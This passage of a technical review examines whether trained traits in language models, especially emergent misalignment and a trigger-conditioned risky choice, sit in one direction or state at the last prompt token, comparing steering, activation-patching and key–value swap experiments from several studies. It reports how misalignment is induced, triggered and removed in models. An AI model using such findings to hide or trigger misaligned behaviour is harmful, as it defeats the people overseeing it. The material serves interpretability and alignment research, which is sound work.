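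They then dropped the adapter and trained a single vector from scratch, adding it only at the last token before the answer. It matched or outperformed fine-tuning. By the study's own measure, one vector at one position was therefore enough to produce a trained trait.

That measure covers a single answer token, which the model predicts from the position that Wang and colleagues edited, so the result doesn't show that the vector would control a long reply. It also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model relies on the last token, because the adapter adds its vector at every token. Training a vector to work at the last token shows that a change there can produce the trait, but the fine-tuned model may use other positions as well.

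In a variant of the experiment, the model had to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues again trained a vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts of the same type, the model's choice followed the trigger almost perfectly. They suspected that the vector changes the last token's queries so that this token attends to the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original model's queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger lost its effect. They call this evidence preliminary, and neither the vector nor the adapter taught the model to report that it had a trigger. Still, a single vector at the last token can work by drawing on the states of earlier tokens, and an experimenter who tested only the vector would miss their contribution.

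The best-known result for emergent misalignment is the "convergent" direction of Soligo and colleagues (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a difference of means over a misaligned model's activations. Models that became misaligned through different datasets gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

Li and colleagues dispute how general this is. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical direction was unrelated to the one from a model trained on insecure code (−0.04). The data's format seems to matter. When they rewrote the medical data as programming tasks and trained Qwen2.5-32B on each version, the similarity between the two directions was only 0.46.

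They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. A "misalignment" direction from one model can have the opposite effect in another, so a test of a trait needs a direction estimated from the model being tested. The contrast used to estimate the direction may also capture more than the trait. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparently rapid reversal of misalignment by a few good examples was largely due to differences in response length, and it reported only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

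Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined the last prompt token directly in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, whereas the earlier cosine similarities don't show where in the sequence a direction appears. They made three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and estimated a misalignment direction for each by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. They then measured whether fine-tuning had moved the activation at the last prompt token towards that direction. At layer 23, its cosine similarity with the direction rose on all ten validation prompts in every model, but only by 0.07 to 0.09 on average. So the direction is reliably present at the last prompt token before the model has written anything, though it makes up a small part of the state there.

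Haseeb and Tahir checked the direction by steering at the same layer. Misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. Their main intervention restored the original model's output in five attention heads per model. This cut misalignment from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model and from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial one. But they replaced the heads' outputs at every token, including the answer tokens, so the reduction can't be attributed to the last prompt token.

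Studies in this literature usually edit many positions, as the table shows. For example, persona vectors are a popular method for character traits, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners read the vector at the last prompt token to predict how strongly the trait will appear, but add it at every step of generation to change the trait.

| Study or method | Trait | Where researchers estimate or read the direction | Where they intervene |
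|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Trained attitude to risk | Last token before the answer | The same token |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Trained misalignment | Estimated over answer tokens, read at the last prompt token | Head outputs at every token |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM* | Trained misalignment | Average over tokens | Every token |
| Persona vectors | Character traits, prompted or trained | Read at the last prompt token | Every generated token |

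A mismatch can also arise within a single method. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) estimates a direction from last-token activations alone, then projects it out at all positions and layers. If the behaviour disappears, the effect may have come from removing the direction at any of those positions or layers.

Successful training with a very small adapter doesn't settle the question of position either. Domingues and colleagues note that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. For an input $x$, such an adapter adds

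$$\Delta(x) = b\,(a\cdot x)$$

with fixed vectors $a$ and $b$. Its output always lies along $b$, so it satisfies the claim about one direction. But it acts on every token it processes, by an amount that varies from token to token, so the trait may still depend on states throughout the sequence.

### Why one state could not replace a persona prompt

In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) ran both the directional and the whole-state test at the last prompt token. The traits were personas such as "an investigative journalist", set by the prompt rather than by training. The main model was Gemma-2-2B, with some checks on two small Qwen models.

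For each persona X and task Y, Xu compared four prompts, using a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person") and a neutral task as the baseline B. At a given layer and position, the effects of persona and task are

$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}$$

If $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_Y$ add up, the state for the full prompt should be close to $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$. Xu replaced the true state at the last prompt token with this sum and kept the persona text in the prompt. Xu then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unpatched model over ten reply tokens, using the same reply text in both runs.

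On 12 short persona–task combinations, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. On 48 combinations with longer personas, it was 0.072 at layer 10 and 0.229 at layer 14. Substitutions at the first two reply tokens gave similar results. So the sum can replace the true state in the early and middle layers with little effect on the next few words.

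This is weaker evidence about the persona than it seems, because the persona text was still in the prompt and the model could attend to it again in the layers above the patch and at every later token. A second experiment shows how much that access matters. Xu chose words typical of each persona, such as "redundancy" for an engineer and "feel heard" for a counsellor, then patched at layer 14 and checked whether any of these words appeared in 80-token replies to 24 combinations of persona and task.

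| State at the last prompt token | Persona text in the prompt | Replies with a persona word |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | 16 of 24 |
| Replaced with the sum | Yes | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect $\Delta_X$ subtracted | Yes | 15 of 24 |
| Unchanged | No | 1 of 24 |

Replacing the last token's state with a sum that includes the persona effect left the replies nearly normal, and subtracting the effect did no more damage. So when the text is present, the persona hardly depends on that component of the state. The near-normal replies after the replacement therefore can't show that the sum carries the persona.

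In the decisive experiment, Xu replaced the full persona with the neutral one, kept the same task, and patched the last prompt token. Xu then measured the median divergence from the reply under the full persona, again over ten tokens and 24 combinations.

| Patch at the last prompt token | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| True state, layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Sum, layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Sum, layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
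| Sum, five layers from 10 to 18 | 2.82 |
| Sum, seven layers from 10 to 22 | 3.04 |
| Sum, nine layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

Even patching in the whole true state at layer 14 lowered the median divergence by only 0.41, or 13 per cent. If the divergence were spread evenly over the ten tokens, a patch that perfectly restored only the first would lower it by 10 per cent. Since the whole state did not restore the persona, a better choice of direction within it would not have done so either.

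Patching more layers didn't help, and the widest sets were almost useless. Xu attributes this to fixing the state at many layers, which stops the model from carrying persona information forward in its own way. But all the multi-layer patches used the sum, which is an approximation of the true state and a poor one in the higher layers. Xu tried the true state at only one layer, so we don't know whether using it at several layers, or at a different one, would work better.

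Xu concludes that the persona reaches the reply through attention to the persona text and the cached states across the prompt. The patching results fit this account but don't test it directly. *A balloon effect* (2026) tests it more directly, using prompted traits that involve animals, colours, emotions, weather and countries. Blocking the answer tokens' attention to the prompt removed 84 per cent of a trait's excess shift in an internal code for size and speed. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that one-position edits also fail for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt.

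A trained trait could behave differently, because the model has no persona text to reread. Loos and Eberle's misalignment results suggest that the last token may matter more for a trained trait than it did for Xu's personas. Only replacing the whole state in the trained model can show how much more.

### Steering a trait and carrying it

A direction can *steer* a trait if adding some amount of it somewhere changes the behaviour. It *carries* the trait if the trait model's own value along that direction is what normally produces the behaviour. Steering experiments often establish only that a direction can steer the trait.

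In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adding an honesty vector reduced the misalignment and raised the honesty score above the original model's. But the vector came from the original model, which didn't have the trait, and making a model more honest can compensate for misalignment whatever caused it. The size of that increase in honesty suggests that the vector compensated for the effects of fine-tuning more than it reversed them.

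Predicting a trait from a state also doesn't show that the state carries it. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues took the original model's state at the last prompt token and measured its distance from the average state on the data later used for fine-tuning. The closer a prompt's state was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 settings. The original model was not misaligned, so its last-token state could not have been carrying the misalignment it predicted.

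Ustaomeroglu and Qu come closer to showing that a model uses the directions that can steer it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, each with its own direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they kept only features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned model less misaligned when subtracted. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for strengthening those features. Averaged over six kinds of training data, this cut emergent misalignment by 93 per cent, while incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning evidently uses these features when it can. But misalignment returned with prolonged training, and the evidence suggested that the model had switched to other features or layers. A direction may therefore carry a trait in one trained model even if fine-tuning can also produce that trait in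 other ways. Because the steering covered all tokens, the study does not show that the last one has a special role.

Failure to steer can also mislead. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on Qwen-2.5-32B that recovered 73 to 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning tasks. Steering with the adapters' own directions gave inconclusive results. Seeing much effect required more than 50 times the normal activation size, and the model then tended to keep backtracking with words such as "Wait". Steering may have worked poorly because the useful signal lies in how the amount $a\cdot x$ in the adapters' formula changes from token to token, and adding a constant discards that variation.

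It is also possible to trace how the effect of steering travels through the network. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) added a direction at one layer, recorded how this shifted the residual stream at later layers, then ran the model again and subtracted the recorded shift at one of them. The outcome was the margin between the correct answer and one suggested in the prompt. If steering changes the margin by $\bar\Delta_{\text{hook}}$ on average, and by $\bar\Delta_{\text{block}}$ with the later subtraction, the mediated fraction is

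$$\frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{hook}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{block}}}{\bar\Delta_{\text{hook}}}$$

Subtracting the shift at any middle layer removed essentially the whole effect for all four directions tested. If the subtraction covers every token, this result is almost guaranteed, because it returns the residual stream to its unsteered state and later layers then compute what they would have without steering. To test position, the experimenter could instead add the direction at the earlier tokens and subtract the resulting shift only at the last prompt token. The mediated fraction would then measure how much of the direction's effect on the answer passes through the last token, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

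## Swapping the exact state

A state swap copies the source's states unchanged, so it can't fail because of a poorly estimated vector or a badly chosen strength. It also changes far more of the state than adding a single direction does. In Llama-3.1-8B, each residual vector has 4,096 entries, so swapping every position of a 50-token prompt at one layer replaces about 200,000 numbers.

A swap that moves this much state can reproduce the source's output in any transformer, even one with random weights. Such a swap provides no evidence about the trait, so the experimenter needs to know before running a swap whether it could fail to reproduce that output.

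### Four choices that define a swap

The experimenter chooses which token positions and layers to replace, whether to replace the residual stream or the keys and values, and whether the source and recipient are two runs of one model or two different models.

*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules given in a prompt, uses about the narrowest swap. It copies the last token's residual vector between two runs of the same model, one layer at a time. At the other extreme, Loos and Eberle swapped the prompt's whole KV cache between two models.

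Replacing a residual vector changes everything the model later computes from it, at that position directly and at later positions through its keys and values. Replacing only a position's keys and values changes what later positions receive from it through attention, and affects the position itself only through its attention to itself. A residual swap at the last prompt token therefore acts directly on the first reply token, while a key–value swap there mainly affects the tokens after that.

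Swaps can also target smaller parts, such as the output of one attention head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) swaps head outputs because in many models several heads share one set of keys and values, so a key–value swap can't isolate a single head.

Swapping states in both directions and combining the results gives a more balanced estimate. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) does this for prompts that say asking for help will lower the score. It swaps residual states between two conditions and subtracts the effect of a random change of equal length. It then takes half the difference between the forward and reverse effects, so a disturbance that pushes the margin the same way in both directions cancels out. The study chose its layers on 128 calibration questions and tested them on 512 others. Testing on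 separate questions matters because a search over layers and positions will usually find something that works by chance.

### Every position at one layer

Suppose both runs use the same model and their prompts have the same number of tokens. Let $H_\ell$ be the residual vectors at all prompt positions after layer $\ell$, and let $F_{>\ell}$ be everything the model does above that layer, including the output matrix. The next-token probabilities are

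$$p = F_{>\ell}(H_\ell)$$

The lower layers influence the next token only through $H_\ell$. If the experimenter replaces the recipient's $H_\ell$ with the source's, then

$$p_{\text{patched}} = F_{>\ell}(H_\ell^{\text{source}}) = p_{\text{source}}$$

If the experimenter replaces the state at every position in a layer, the recovered share for the next token is exactly 1, whichever layer they choose. Replacing just the last token's state guarantees this only at the top layer, where the next-token prediction depends on nothing else.

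The guarantee covers only the first reply token. When the model processes that token, the layers above $\ell$ attend to keys and values computed from the source's states, but layers 1 to $\ell$ still attend to the recipient's cache. In a 32-layer model with a swap after layer 16, half the layers use the source's prompt and half use the recipient's, so the rest of the reply may follow either the source or the recipient.

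After such a swap, the margin on the first reply token is useless for studying a prompted trait, because the swap has fixed that token to match the source. The rate of the trait over a long reply shows how far the trait depends on what later tokens attend to in the lower layers, although some of the effect may still come from the matched first word.

### Keys and values at every layer

A different swap reproduces the source's whole reply. Gao and Gao (2026) prove this in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* by induction over the layers. The source prompt A and recipient prompt B have the same length and can differ only at a set of positions $S$, which excludes the last prompt token. At every layer of the run on B, the swap replaces the keys and values at the positions in $S$ with those from A. According to the proof, every position outside $S$ then has exactly the same residual vector as in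 the run on A.

The claim holds at the input, because positions outside $S$ contain the same tokens in both prompts and so have the same embeddings.

Now suppose it holds on entry to layer $\ell$, and consider any position $p$ outside $S$. Its query comes from its own vector, which matches A by assumption. The keys and values it reads from other positions outside $S$ match for the same reason, and those inside $S$ match because the experimenter replaced them. Its attention output is therefore

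$$\sum_{j \le p,\; j \notin S} a^{A}_{pj}\, v^{A}_j \;+\; \sum_{j \le p,\; j \in S} a^{A}_{pj}\, v^{A}_j$$

which is the attention output at $p$ in the run on A. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so its output matches too. The vector at $p$ thus matches on entry to the next layer, and the argument repeats up to the top. The last prompt token then gives A's next-token probabilities.

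The same reasoning covers the reply. If both runs choose tokens by the same rule and with the same random draws, they choose the same first reply token. That token adds one more position outside $S$, and the induction applies to it too.

The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Gao and Gao credit a reviewer with pointing this out and checking it on transformers with random weights. It also explains why the earlier advice was to leave the instruction itself alone when testing a prompted trait. Suppose one prompt begins "You are cheerful" and another "You are careful", and the adjective is one token in each. Copying the keys and values at "cheerful" into the "careful" run, at every layer, produces the cheerful reply in full. This swap has the same effect as changing the word, so it isn't evidence that the trait sits at one token.

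### What restricted swaps add

Gao and Gao's experiments show how a full swap differs from an informative one. They studied in-context learning, with no trained trait. Each prompt listed short sentences followed by invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model had to label a new sentence. They measured the log-odds margin between the correct label and the other one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). At a margin of 2 nats, the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

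First, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt and put the label tokens' keys and values from the exchanged prompt into the original run. Doing so at all layers changed the margin by −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, −5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. Each change equaled the full effect of exchanging the labels, as the proof requires. The size of the effect shows how strongly the models follow the labels, but the exact match only confirms that the code works.

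The restricted swaps could have failed. In SmolLM3-3B, swapping the label tokens' keys and values only in layers 21 to 29 changed the margin by −2.94 nats, about half the full effect. In Qwen3-4B, swapping only the values in those layers produced 86 per cent of the full effect. These values come in 72 groups, each shared by several attention heads, and three of the groups accounted for about half the effect.

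In a second experiment, Gao and Gao kept the labels and replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite kind, so that "foo" now followed a complaint. They then swapped states at the label tokens. These tokens are the same in both prompts, so the proof doesn't cover the swap, whichever layers are swapped. Any effect must come from information about the sentence that the model has moved to the label.

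| Change to the prompt (Qwen3-4B) | What they swapped at the label tokens | Change in margin, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | Keys and values, all layers | −7.18 (the full effect) |
| Labels exchanged | Values read by eight selected heads | −2.16 |
| Labels exchanged | Keys read by the same heads | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced | Nothing; the changed prompt itself | −2.87 (the full effect) |
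| One sentence replaced | States in layers 21 to 29 | −2.35 |
| One sentence replaced | Keys read by the same heads | −0.55 |
| One sentence replaced | Values read by the same heads | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels changes the values in the state, which other tokens copy. Replacing a sentence changes the keys in the same state, which affect how much attention each label token receives. Gao and Gao conclude that each label token stores the kind of sentence before it as a key and the label itself as a value.

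Replacing a sentence with another of the same kind and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, and no state swap from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06. The effect therefore depends on the kind of sentence and very little on its wording.

Restricting the swap to certain layers also shows in which layers the information is available. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing a sentence changed the margin by −0.23 nats. Swapping the label tokens' keys and values changed it by −0.02 in the layers below 7, −0.15 in layers 7 to 13, −0.15 in layers 14 to 20, and −0.04 in the layers above 20. These four effects sum to −0.36, a larger change than replacing the sentence produced, so they overlap and can't be read as separate shares.

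### Why two models make the swap a real test

For a trained trait, both models read the same text and the weights differ. Let $F^{1}_{>\ell}$ and $F^{0}_{>\ell}$ be the upper parts of the trait model and the control model. If the experimenter moves the trait model's states at every position into the control model, then

$$p_{\text{patched}} = F^{0}_{>\ell}(H^{1}_\ell), \qquad p_{\text{trait}} = F^{1}_{>\ell}(H^{1}_\ell)$$

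The two agree only if the control model's upper layers process these states the same way the trait model's do. The control model never had the training that produced these states, so its weights must be able to produce the trait from a state taken from the trait model.

The induction also fails. The two texts are identical, so $S$ is empty and there is nothing to replace. If the experimenter replaces some positions anyway, the others still diverge from the trait model's values at the first layer that training changed, because the two models have different weights there.

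Models in which training changed only some layers are an exception. Wang and colleagues trained an attitude to risk into a model using an adapter on layer 22 alone. Swapping every position below layer 22 does nothing there, because the two models' states are still identical. Swapping after layer 22 must reproduce the next token, because all the weights above it are the same. The experimenter would therefore know before starting that a plot of recovered share against layer jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 22. The rest of the reply is still a real test, because new tokens pass through the control model's own layer 22.

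| What the experimenter replaces | Two runs of one model | Trait state into control model, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every position, one layer | The first reply token must match the source; later ones need not | Can fail, unless training left everything above that layer unchanged |
| Keys and values at every layer, wherever the prompts differ | The whole reply must match the source | Does not apply, because the prompts are the same |
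| Fewer positions or layers than these | Can fail below the top layer | Can fail below the top layer |

*Represented but misread* shows how far a swap between two models can depart from its source. It swapped all positions at one layer between base models and their supervised fine-tuned versions. The models judged whether a human or an AI wrote German textbook summaries, so the trained difference was in a judgement rather than in tone or character. The score was $d'$, which measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of text. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that the model tends to order them the wrong way round.

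| First 8 layers of Apertus 1.5 8B | Remaining 24 layers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

Moving the fine-tuned model's states into the base model removed its ability to tell the texts apart and lowered its score from 0.43 to $-0.50$, well below the fine-tuned model's $-0.04$. The recovered share is $(-0.50 - 0.43)/(-0.04 - 0.43)$, or 198 per cent. The early layers clearly matter, but the combined model behaves in a way that neither original does.

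One explanation is that joining two models simply disturbs them. But all the combined models still produced fluent text, and they stayed close to the originals on a test of factual statements, where fine-tuned and base models performed about equally well. The study notes that this control isn't decisive, because the models were far above chance on the factual statements but close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts.

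A successful swap between models is therefore more conclusive than a failed one. If the control model shows the trait after the swap, and a state from an unrelated source doesn't have the same effect, the transferred states were enough to produce the trait with the control model's own weights. If the trait doesn't appear, either the states lack the necessary information or the control model's upper layers can't use it.

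### Moving one word's states between models

Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, did a partial swap between a trained and an untrained model. They trained Show-o2, which processes text and images in one transformer, to answer questions about what had happened to an object, such as whether bread left in a toaster is now white or brown. The training used pictures and never gave the correct words. The model drew an image from the internal state of one word, and training adjusted that state until the image showed the right outcome. The model learned something closer to a skill than to a trait such as flattery, but the same design applies directly to traits.

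Braun and colleagues then gave both models the same 56 stories. At each of the 28 layers, they replaced the untrained model's residual vector for the story's subject with the vector from the trained model. The untrained model recomputed every other position with its own weights. Replacing a model's vector with its own copy reproduced every answer margin exactly in both models.

The untrained model answered 41 of the 56 stories correctly, with an average margin of 1.02. Braun and colleagues repeated the swap with three separately trained models.

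| Training run | Correct, trained model | Correct, untrained model after swap | Margin, trained model | Margin, untrained model after swap | Share of margin gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 1.97 | 1.38 | 38% |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 2.07 | 1.43 | 39% |
| 3 | 51 | 49 | 3.50 | 1.53 | 21% |

The swap recovered 100, 120 and 80 per cent of the improvement in the number of correct answers, so one word's states seem to account for nearly all of it. But it recovered only between a fifth and two fifths of the improvement in average margin. An answer changes as soon as its margin crosses zero, so a small increase can correct the few stories that were close, and anything the trained model gains beyond that doesn't affect the count. The margin is therefore the better measure here of how much of the change passes through the word, and by that measure most of the change is due to other positions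 or to the weights that process them.

The third model had by far the largest gain in margin, but its states transferred only slightly more than the others' did (0.51, against 0.36 and 0.41). So most of its extra gain didn't pass through the subject's states, at least in a form the untrained model could use.

Replacing only the state that enters the last layer had almost no effect. The average margin stayed within 0.01 of the original, and 40 answers were correct. Later tokens can use the replaced state in only one layer, so this result is weak evidence about what the state contains.

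All three models had trained on these same 56 stories, so the swap may have carried over what they learned about particular stories instead of a general ability. The self-swap can't settle this or show whether some other foreign state at the subject would have helped. Swapping in the subject's states from a model trained on pictures of the wrong outcome would test the latter.

### Swapping keys and values separately

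Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split a key–value swap in two in *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, using GPT-2 on a task with three operations: addition, subtraction and copying. The model's weights stayed fixed, and learned input vectors at a control token selected the operation. A patch derived from those vectors, placed at the control token in the first layer, selected the right operation with 0.799 accuracy. A reduced version of the patch reached 0.541, compared with 0.333 for chance.

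Lu and colleagues then ran the model with the full patch and replaced the keys, the values or both with those from the run with the reduced patch.

| Keys from | Values from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full patch | Full patch | 0.799 |
| Reduced patch | Full patch | 0.723 |
| Full patch | Reduced patch | 0.611 |
| Reduced patch | Reduced patch | 0.541 |

Replacing the keys removed 29 per cent of the difference between the two patches, and replacing the values removed 73 per cent. The two effects add up to almost exactly the joint effect, so the interaction is close to zero in this task.

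Replacing both keys and values gave exactly the accuracy of the reduced patch, and the opposite swap gave exactly that of the full patch. The two runs differ only at the control token, so if the swap covers every layer above the patch, both matches follow from the induction. Lu and colleagues treat these matches as their strongest evidence of transfer, but the separate swaps of keys and values are more informative.

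In a similar task with Qwen models, moving the values alone gave perfect accuracy, while moving the keys alone failed. In one rerun with Qwen2.5, random keys and values with the same overall statistics as the real ones reached 0.863 accuracy. When Lu and colleagues made the task's labels harder to guess, this random control fell to 0.488, while the real values still gave perfect accuracy. They found no clean difference between values from the matching example and values from another. They accept that the Qwen results don't establish whether the model uses content specific to the source.

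Swapping only keys and values can also miss part of the altered state. When GPT-2 had to copy ten tokens, the full patch produced 70.0 per cent of them correctly. Moving the patched run's keys and values into the baseline run gave 50.4 per cent, and moving the queries as well gave 65.0 per cent. The queries can therefore carry part of the altered state. A swap that covers only the cache tests what later tokens can read from the prompt, but the recipient still computes the queries they use to read it.

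### Which part of the state did the work

A successful whole-state swap shows that something in the state was enough to produce the effect, but not what it was. Braun and colleagues note that their swap moved everything in the subject's states, so it can't show that the information visible in the pictures changed the answers. The same limit applies to a trained trait, because the trait model's states also contain general drift from fine-tuning and the topic and wording of the prompt.

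An experiment with small models shows how easily a whole-state swap can mislead. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained transformers from scratch to follow chains of relations between entities. The model applied the same three layers repeatedly and used one relation on each pass. When they replaced a relation token's state with the same token's state from two passes later, after the model had used the relation, accuracy at that step dropped to 9.4 per cent. The drop seems to show that the later state no longer contained the relation.

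Adding a single direction to the later state restored accuracy to 93.8 per cent, the same as with no swap. The direction was estimated from the average difference between unused and used relations. A random direction of equal length left accuracy at 9.4 per cent. So the later state still contained the relation and only lacked a signal marking it as ready for use. The swap had changed that signal along with everything else.

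The equivalent test for a trait combines the swap with the direction from the previous section. The experimenter moves the trait model's vector $h^{T}$ into the control model at each chosen position, but keeps the control model's value along the proposed direction $\hat v$:

$$h \leftarrow h^{T} - \left[(h^{T} - h^{C})\cdot \hat v\right]\hat v$$

If the full swap produces the trait and this version doesn't, the trait depends on that direction within the swapped states. If both produce the trait, something else in the states is enough to produce it.

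Changing the source prompt can also narrow the possible explanations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* takes states from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different random tokens. Any effect that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. For a trait such as warmth, the experimenter could take the trait model's states from an unrelated question of the same length. If the reply becomes warmer, the transferred states contain something general about warmth, though the reply may also shift towards answering the unrelated question.

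A swap also can't show which weights training changed to produce the state. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version specialised in following instructions, on the same inputs. They replaced the activation of one attention head or neuron at a time, and in a separate test replaced that component's weights. An activation from the specialised model reflects every trained change in the layers below it, so copying it into the base model can transfer the behaviour even if training barely changed the component's own weights. Replacing only the weights leaves the component's inputs as they were in the base model.

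Replacing weights implicated components in the early layers, while replacing activations also implicated attention heads in the middle layers that gather and pass on the early components' output. Sun and colleagues scored both tests mainly by how closely an internal vector resembled one associated with following instructions, so the results are more about how that internal state forms than about what the model writes.

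## Crossing the source of the state with what follows it

If the control model shows the trait in 45 per cent of replies after receiving the trait model's state, that state can clearly produce much of the trait. But this single swap doesn't show how much of the trait would remain if the trait model lost that state. The source-by-suffix design measures both effects by pairing each state with each suffix and scoring all four combinations.

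### Source effect, suffix effect and interaction

Write $Y_{sf}$ for the trait score when the state comes from $s$ and the suffix from $f$, with 1 for trait and 0 for control. The source of the state always comes first, so $Y_{10}$ is the score for a trait state with a control suffix. Take an invented case with these scores:

| State | Trait suffix | Control suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.65 | 0.45 |
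| Control | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The *source effect* is the average gain from using the trait state instead of the control state:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{11}-Y_{01}) + (Y_{10}-Y_{00})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 + 0.40) = 0.45$$

The *suffix effect* is the average gain from using the trait suffix:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{11}-Y_{10}) + (Y_{01}-Y_{00})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15$$

The interaction, as before, compares what the trait state adds with each suffix:

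$$(Y_{11}-Y_{01}) - (Y_{10}-Y_{00}) = 0.50 - 0.40 = +0.10$$

The two averages always add up to the total effect, here 0.60, because each includes half of the interaction. This holds even when the trait needs both the state and what follows it, or when either is enough, so an experimenter should also report all four scores.

The interaction also takes more data to measure than the source effect. With 200 independent replies per cell, the 95 per cent interval in this case runs from 0.39 to 0.51 for the source effect and from −0.01 to 0.21 for the interaction, so the interaction's sign would be uncertain.

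### Why the sign can depend on the scale

In the invented case, the trait suffix adds 20 percentage points after a trait state and 10 after a control state. Measured in odds, the order reverses. Going from 45 to 65 per cent multiplies the odds of the trait by 2.3, while going from 5 to 15 per cent multiplies them by 3.4. In log-odds, the interaction is

$$\log\frac{0.65}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.45}{0.55} - \log\frac{0.15}{0.85} + \log\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -0.39$$

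The same four scores therefore give a positive interaction in probabilities and a negative one in log-odds. Both scales are valid, since probabilities measure how many more replies show the trait, and log-odds are closer to the logits from which a model computes a single next token. Experimenters should choose a scale before seeing the results and name it when they claim that the state and the suffix "work together."

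Some interactions keep their sign on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. For example, the interaction would be positive on all such scales if the trait suffix raised the score after a trait state and lowered it after a control state.

### What each mixed cell tests

The cell $Y_{10}$, a trait state with a control suffix, tests whether the state is sufficient. The cell $Y_{01}$, a control state with a trait suffix, tests whether the trait model relies on its own state. A reciprocal swap fills both cells. Let $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$ be their recovered shares. Dividing the interaction by the total effect gives

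$$\frac{\text{Interaction}}{\text{Total effect}} = 1 - R_{10} - R_{01}$$

In the invented case, $R_{10} = 0.40/0.60 = 0.67$ and $R_{01} = 0.10/0.60 = 0.17$, so the interaction is 0.17 of the total effect. If the two shares add to 1, the state and the suffix contribute separately. A sum above 1 means their contributions overlap, and a sum below 1 means part of the trait appears only when both are present.

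Neither cell's value determines the other's. If $R_{10}$ is 0.9, replacing the trait model's state removes the trait when $R_{01}$ is 0 but has little effect when $R_{01}$ is also 0.9.

### Varying the later text or the later weights

An experimenter can vary either part of the suffix, the remaining tokens or the weights.

Varying the text within one model shows whether a state still matters once particular words follow it. The REACT experiment on safety steering did this by crossing an edited or unedited state with the word that each run produced next. On StrongREJECT, the source effect was 0.4 percentage points, the suffix effect was 50.2 and the interaction was 1.3.

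Varying the weights while keeping the text fixed tests whether the control model's weights can produce the trait from the trait model's state, and whether the trait model's weights can produce it without that state. This is usually what we want to know about a trained trait. But if each model writes its own reply, the text varies along with the weights, so separating their effects also requires a score on fixed text.

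When the later text is held fixed, a swap test needs cases where the two states should lead to different outputs. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) trained transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to track a changing state. It swapped one internal state and gave both runs the same remaining inputs. It scored only pairs of runs whose correct continuations differed, because otherwise a model that ignored the swap would appear to have followed it. In each of ten models, all 237 such pairs followed the source exactly from position 9 to position 32. For sycophancy, the equivalent precaution is to test with false claims, since both models should agree with true ones.

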